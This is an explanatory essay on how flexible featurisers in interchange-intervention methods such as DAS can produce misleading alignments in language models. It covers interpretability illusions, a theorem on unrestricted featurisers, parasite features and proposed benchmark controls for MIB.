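Interchange interventions only partly succeed in ruling out information that a network holds but never uses. On CausalGym, DAS made a person's gender control the choice between "dog" and "give", a link there was no reason to expect in the model. More flexible featurisers can create such links more easily, so a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) may reflect a more flexible featuriser rather than a better explanation.

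### Two directions that only work together

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues describe one way this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). A hidden vector may contain a direction that separates the inputs but that later layers do not use. It may also contain a dormant direction, which has the same value on every normal input but would affect the output if that value changed. A featuriser can combine these two directions into one.

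Suppose a layer holds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. When the right answer is "Mary", *a* and *c* are both 1, and when it is "John", they are both −1. *b* is always 0. Later layers calculate *c* + 2*b* and answer "Mary" if the result is positive and "John" if it is negative, so the network uses *c* and ignores *a*. The table shows what happens when a researcher swaps values from a "John" sentence into a "Mary" sentence.

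| What the researcher swaps | *a* | *b* | *c* | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Mary |
| *c* | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | John |
| *a* | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Mary |
| *b* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Mary |
| the direction halfway between *a* and *b* | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | John |

In the last row, the two sentences differ along the swapped direction only because they differ in *a*. But moving along that direction also lowers *b* to −1, which changes the answer. DAS trains on the output alone, so it can't distinguish this swap from the swap of *c*.

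Makelov and colleagues call such cases interpretability illusions, because the swap relies on a part of the vector that later layers ignore. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises a reply by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who argue that a genuine representation can also lie partly in directions that later layers ignore. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the published version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

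A small change to the example supports the reply. Suppose the network stores the answer in both *a* and *b*, each 1 for "Mary" and −1 for "John", and later layers read only *b*. The halfway direction is now exactly where the network writes the answer, even though later layers still ignore its *a* component. So a swap is not necessarily misleading just because later layers ignore part of what it changes.

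The swap creates different vectors in the two cases. In the changed example, *a* and *b* both become −1, as they do in any "John" sentence. In the original example, they become 0 and −1, a combination that no sentence produces. A researcher can check for such unusual vectors, but some departures from normal activations are harmless, according to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*.

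### A theorem about featurisers without limits

DAS can only rotate a vector. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if a featuriser can be any invertible function. They proved that some featuriser will then match the network perfectly to any algorithm for the task, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of all finite texts.
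2. No two inputs produce the same hidden vector in any layer.
3. For every possible answer, each layer has some hidden vector that would make the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

They show that the second assumption, which may seem the most doubtful, holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, provided the weights are exact real numbers. The fifth assumption limits the theorem to networks that already give the right answers. For those networks, the theorem implies that interchange interventions can't reveal how they get the answers, which is a narrower result than the claim that any algorithm fits any network.

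The carry in an addition problem illustrates the proof. Each problem produces its own vector, so the featuriser can choose new coordinates in which each coordinate alone identifies the whole problem. Suppose a researcher matches the first coordinate to the carry and swaps its value from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25. The first coordinate now identifies 30 + 47 and the others identify 17 + 25. No ordinary input produces this mixture, but it contains enough information to work out the causal model's answer, 32.

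The inverse featuriser can map the mixture to any vector that isn't already in use, including one that makes the network output 32. It can do the same for every other pair of sums, because there are always more unused vectors than pairs. The featuriser is then a lookup table that contains the whole algorithm, and the network only turns each vector into an answer. A rotation can't do this, because it applies the same linear map to every vector, so the destination for each pair can't be set separately.

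The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a featuriser from a limited number of examples, or that it would work on new ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

To find out what featurisers can learn in practice, researchers compared rotations with RevNets, neural networks that can be run backwards. A RevNet with more or wider layers can represent more complicated functions.

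Their first task was the one from the original DAS experiments, in which a small network judges whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. With rotations, the IIA for the variables that record whether each pair matches dropped substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the network had finished using them by then. With a RevNet, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence about where the network uses these variables.

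They then tried a network with random weights. The most flexible RevNet reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, on a task where guessing gives about 50%. Since the network had learned nothing, the featuriser must have supplied much of the computation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues ran a more direct test, using networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether *x* and *y* are both true or *y* and *z* are both true. One algorithm checks each pair separately, then checks whether either pair passed. Another first checks whether *x* or *z* is true, then whether *y* is also true. They trained one network to follow each algorithm and tested both algorithms on both networks.

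With rotations, the right algorithm scored almost perfectly at the layer where the researchers had trained it in. The wrong one scored about 75% on one network and 65% on the other. With RevNets, the two algorithms scored almost the same. This is stronger evidence than the test on random weights, because the networks did solve the task and the researchers knew how. A benchmark that used the RevNet's score would not have distinguished the true explanation from the false one.

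RevNets did not always find the featuriser that should exist according to the theorem. For an algorithm whose variable was the first object, even RevNets scored about 50%. A RevNet could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but it stayed below 55% on a training set of 1.28 million, probably because it was too small to represent a suitable featuriser.

### Mary and John in models that can't do the task

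The IOI experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The causal model had one variable, which recorded whether the giver's name came first or second in the opening clause. The evaluation compared only the two names in the sentence, so guessing would again score 50%.

RevNets reached perfect or nearly perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. They could also align the algorithm with the trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task, though less accurately than with the untrained versions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suggest that late in training, the hidden vectors of small models become too similar for a featuriser to extract the necessary information.

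The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer RevNet had a nearly perfect IIA from the start of training, while rotations came close to that only at the end, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy. This makes rotations look much more trustworthy than the RevNet. But their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so a rotation may also add something that the model can't do.

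The test sentences in these experiments were new but reused names from the training sentences. When the two sets shared no names, the RevNet no longer found an alignment in the untrained 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model, the RevNet still scored perfectly and a rotation scored reasonably well. The RevNet had apparently learned to handle particular names in the untrained model. Changing the names was enough to distinguish the trained model from the untrained one, but the test covered only one layer of this one model.

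### What should count as evidence

One response to the theorem is to allow only rotations or other linear featurisers. These could miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, as the MIB paper suggested for the carry. It is unclear how serious this limitation is. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote that they knew of small recurrent networks with non-linear representations, but of no causal variable stored that way in a pretrained large language model.

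Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. Researchers with good reason to expect a linear representation can restrict the featuriser, while others have to balance its accuracy against its complexity. There is no agreed way to do this, and researchers who worked on probes faced the same problem without settling it.

Another response is to require the featuriser to work on new inputs. This guards well against lookup tables, as the test with new names showed, but only if the inputs are more than new arrangements of familiar words.

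Geiger, Harding and Icard instead ask which interventions count as evidence. A simple swap in a featuriser's coordinates may correspond to a complicated operation on the original network. They illustrate this with a circuit that compares the objects in two pairs. The circuit computes whether the first pair matches but does not use the result, and computes its final answer directly from all four objects.

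An invertible change of variables makes this circuit equivalent to one that compares each pair and then compares the two results. In the new variables, a researcher can set the first comparison to "different". In the original circuit, the same intervention requires rewriting the rule for the final answer so that it depends only on the second pair. The circuit therefore counts as using the first comparison if interventions may rewrite rules, but not if they may only change stored values.

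In their account, a claim that a network implements an algorithm is always relative to a class of permitted featurisers, and the choice of class should depend on what the explanation is for. An IIA score is therefore incomplete unless the benchmark also states which featurisers it allowed, though the account doesn't provide a rule for choosing them.

### Finding the inputs where an alignment holds

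An average IIA can hide a clear boundary between inputs that fit the causal model and inputs that don't. For example, the directions that Muratore and Mathis trained on multiple-choice questions worked for lettered options but often failed for digits.

Researchers can find such boundaries by recording the result for every pair of base and source inputs instead of only the average. Suppose 100 sums fall into two groups of 50, and swaps always succeed within a group but always fail between groups. The causal model would describe the variable well within each group, but the network would store it differently in the two groups. The IIA over all ordered pairs of different sums would be about 49%, which looks like a poor alignment everywhere.

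The groups need a separate test, because a researcher who is free to discard failures can make almost any alignment look good. For example, if the first group seems to contain all sums below 50, that rule should also hold for sums that were not used to find it.

A perfect IIA is not always the right target. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a network that gives the wrong answer for one pair of different objects because it treats them as the same. An algorithm with an exception for that pair would match the network exactly, but the simpler algorithm without it may be the better explanation, because it predicts most of the behaviour and lets the researcher describe the exception as a mistake.

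### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed that restricting featurisers to linear functions doesn't remove the problem. They describe a parasite feature, which combines two directions that the network uses independently or not at all. Inputs separate into two classes along the discriminative direction, and moving along the steering direction changes the output. The featuriser uses the difference between two inputs in the discriminative direction to push the vector along the steering direction.

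Their main example is an invented grammar rule in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" should continue with "is", and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". No competent model of English follows this rule, but such a model does represent gender and can choose between "is" and "are", so it may have both directions the rule requires.

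This differs from the illusion Makelov and colleagues described, because the steering direction need not be dormant. The model may use it whenever a sentence has a plural subject. A swap can then produce a fairly normal vector, so a check for unusual activations might not flag it.

### Why a little more freedom helps

Swapping one coordinate of a linear featuriser changes the hidden vector to

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

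The swap reads the difference between the inputs along the direction *r* and writes it along *w*. In a rotation, *r* and *w* must be the same. In other invertible linear functions, they can differ, and *w* can also be longer, which amplifies the change.

Suppose a model stores gender as −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and stores a second number that is −3 in every sentence. The model outputs "is" when the second number is negative and "are" when it is positive. A one-dimensional rotation shifts the second number most when its direction is halfway between the two axes. Even then, the gender difference of 2 raises the second number by only 1, to −2, and the model still outputs "is". A linear featuriser can read gender alone and add four times the difference to the second number, which raises it to 5, so the model outputs "are".

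Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear featuriser can always find a parasite feature if the two classes are far enough apart relative to the variation within each class. Rotations can find one too, but under stricter conditions, because they can't amplify the difference.

Their experiments compared rotations with a slightly more flexible featuriser, which rotates the vector, applies an invertible linear function to two of the resulting coordinates, and then swaps one of them. On the invented grammar rule in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, this featuriser had strong effects across many layers. Rotations had some effect but were less consistent.

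The next table gives the best layer for two other models. The scores are log odds-ratios as in CausalGym, so 0 means no effect.

| Model | Rotation | Rotation plus linear function |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 2.83 |

A score of 2.5 means the swap made the intended verb form about 12 times as probable relative to the other. In GPT-2 medium, plain rotations created the false link just as effectively as the more flexible featuriser. Benchmark designers therefore can't assume that DAS avoids this problem just because it only rotates.

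### The carry again

The invented grammar rule is harmless in practice, because nobody would propose it as an explanation. The carry in MIB's addition task is a more serious case. Ordinary DAS had found only weak signs of it in Llama-3.1, but the featuriser with the extra linear function controlled it with high accuracy on new sums. Someone who saw only that score might conclude that the featuriser had located the model's carry variable.

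Three further results suggest otherwise. In a plot of the two coordinates, sums with a carry separated from sums without one along one diagonal, but moving along the other diagonal changed the answer by 10. In the same kind of plot for ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the sentences lay in the regions that produced their own verb forms.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues also removed the two coordinates from the model. Its accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. About 45% of sums with random final digits need a carry, so removing a variable the model depended on should have reduced accuracy far more. But other parts of a model can compensate for a missing one, and the authors accept that this test isn't conclusive.

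The most telling result came when they trained the featuriser to make the carry add or subtract another number, from 1 to 9, instead of 10. It succeeded with at least 96.6% accuracy for every number. Addition doesn't require a model to link the carry to a change of 7, so the featuriser's success with 10 is little evidence that the model itself links the carry to a change of 10.

Llama-3.1 might still have a carry variable, stored in a form that these featurisers can't find. But the experiment changes how to read MIB's carry ranking, because a method could move well ahead of DAS by finding a parasite feature.

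### Controls for a variable benchmark

A benchmark can run the same featuriser in situations where it should fail. The table lists four such controls and a limit on the featuriser's capacity, and compares them with MIB's variable track.

| Control | What it can expose | In MIB? |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | a featuriser that builds the variable itself | No, all its language models are trained |
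| Models that fail the task | a featuriser that supplies a missing skill | No, an accuracy threshold is meant to exclude them |
| Arbitrary labels | a featuriser that can link a variable to any output | No, its baselines train only on the proposed causal models |
| A capacity limit | gains that come only from extra flexibility | No, it has ranked non-linear entries beside linear ones |
| New inputs | memorised names, words or numbers | Partly |

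MIB comes closest on new inputs. Its private IOI sentences use new names, which should reveal a featuriser that works only on familiar names. Its private sums are a weaker test because they use the same range of numbers as the public ones.

Testing on new inputs doesn't catch every problem, though. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues made the topic of a review control whether Llama-3.1 called it positive or negative. Swapping "food" for "entertainment" had a log odds-ratio of 3.6 on nouns and adjectives absent from training. The false link generalised because the model does distinguish the two topics and can choose between the two verdicts.

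Testing the featuriser on an untrained network might not detect this either, since the network may have no usable steering direction. Arbitrary labels are the better test for parasite features. For the carry, an entrant could train the featuriser once with a change of 10 and once with a change of 7, using the same data and settings. If both scored 97%, the benchmark should give little weight to the score for 10. If the score for 7 were far lower, the score for 10 would be much stronger evidence that the model uses a carry.

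A capacity limit is harder to set. Allowing only linear featurisers is too loose, because the featuriser that controlled the carry was linear. But a limit strict enough to exclude all parasite features might also exclude real variables. Entrants could instead report their scores at several capacities, from single neurons through rotations to small RevNets, alongside the same featurisers' scores on the controls. A method would then get credit for the gap between its score and the control score at each capacity. Like CausalGym's correction, this gap would be only a rough guide.

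These checks are practical for models the size of those in MIB. Training the carry featuriser for one layer of Llama-3.1 took 95 minutes on a single A40 GPU, so a second run with arbitrary labels would take about as long.
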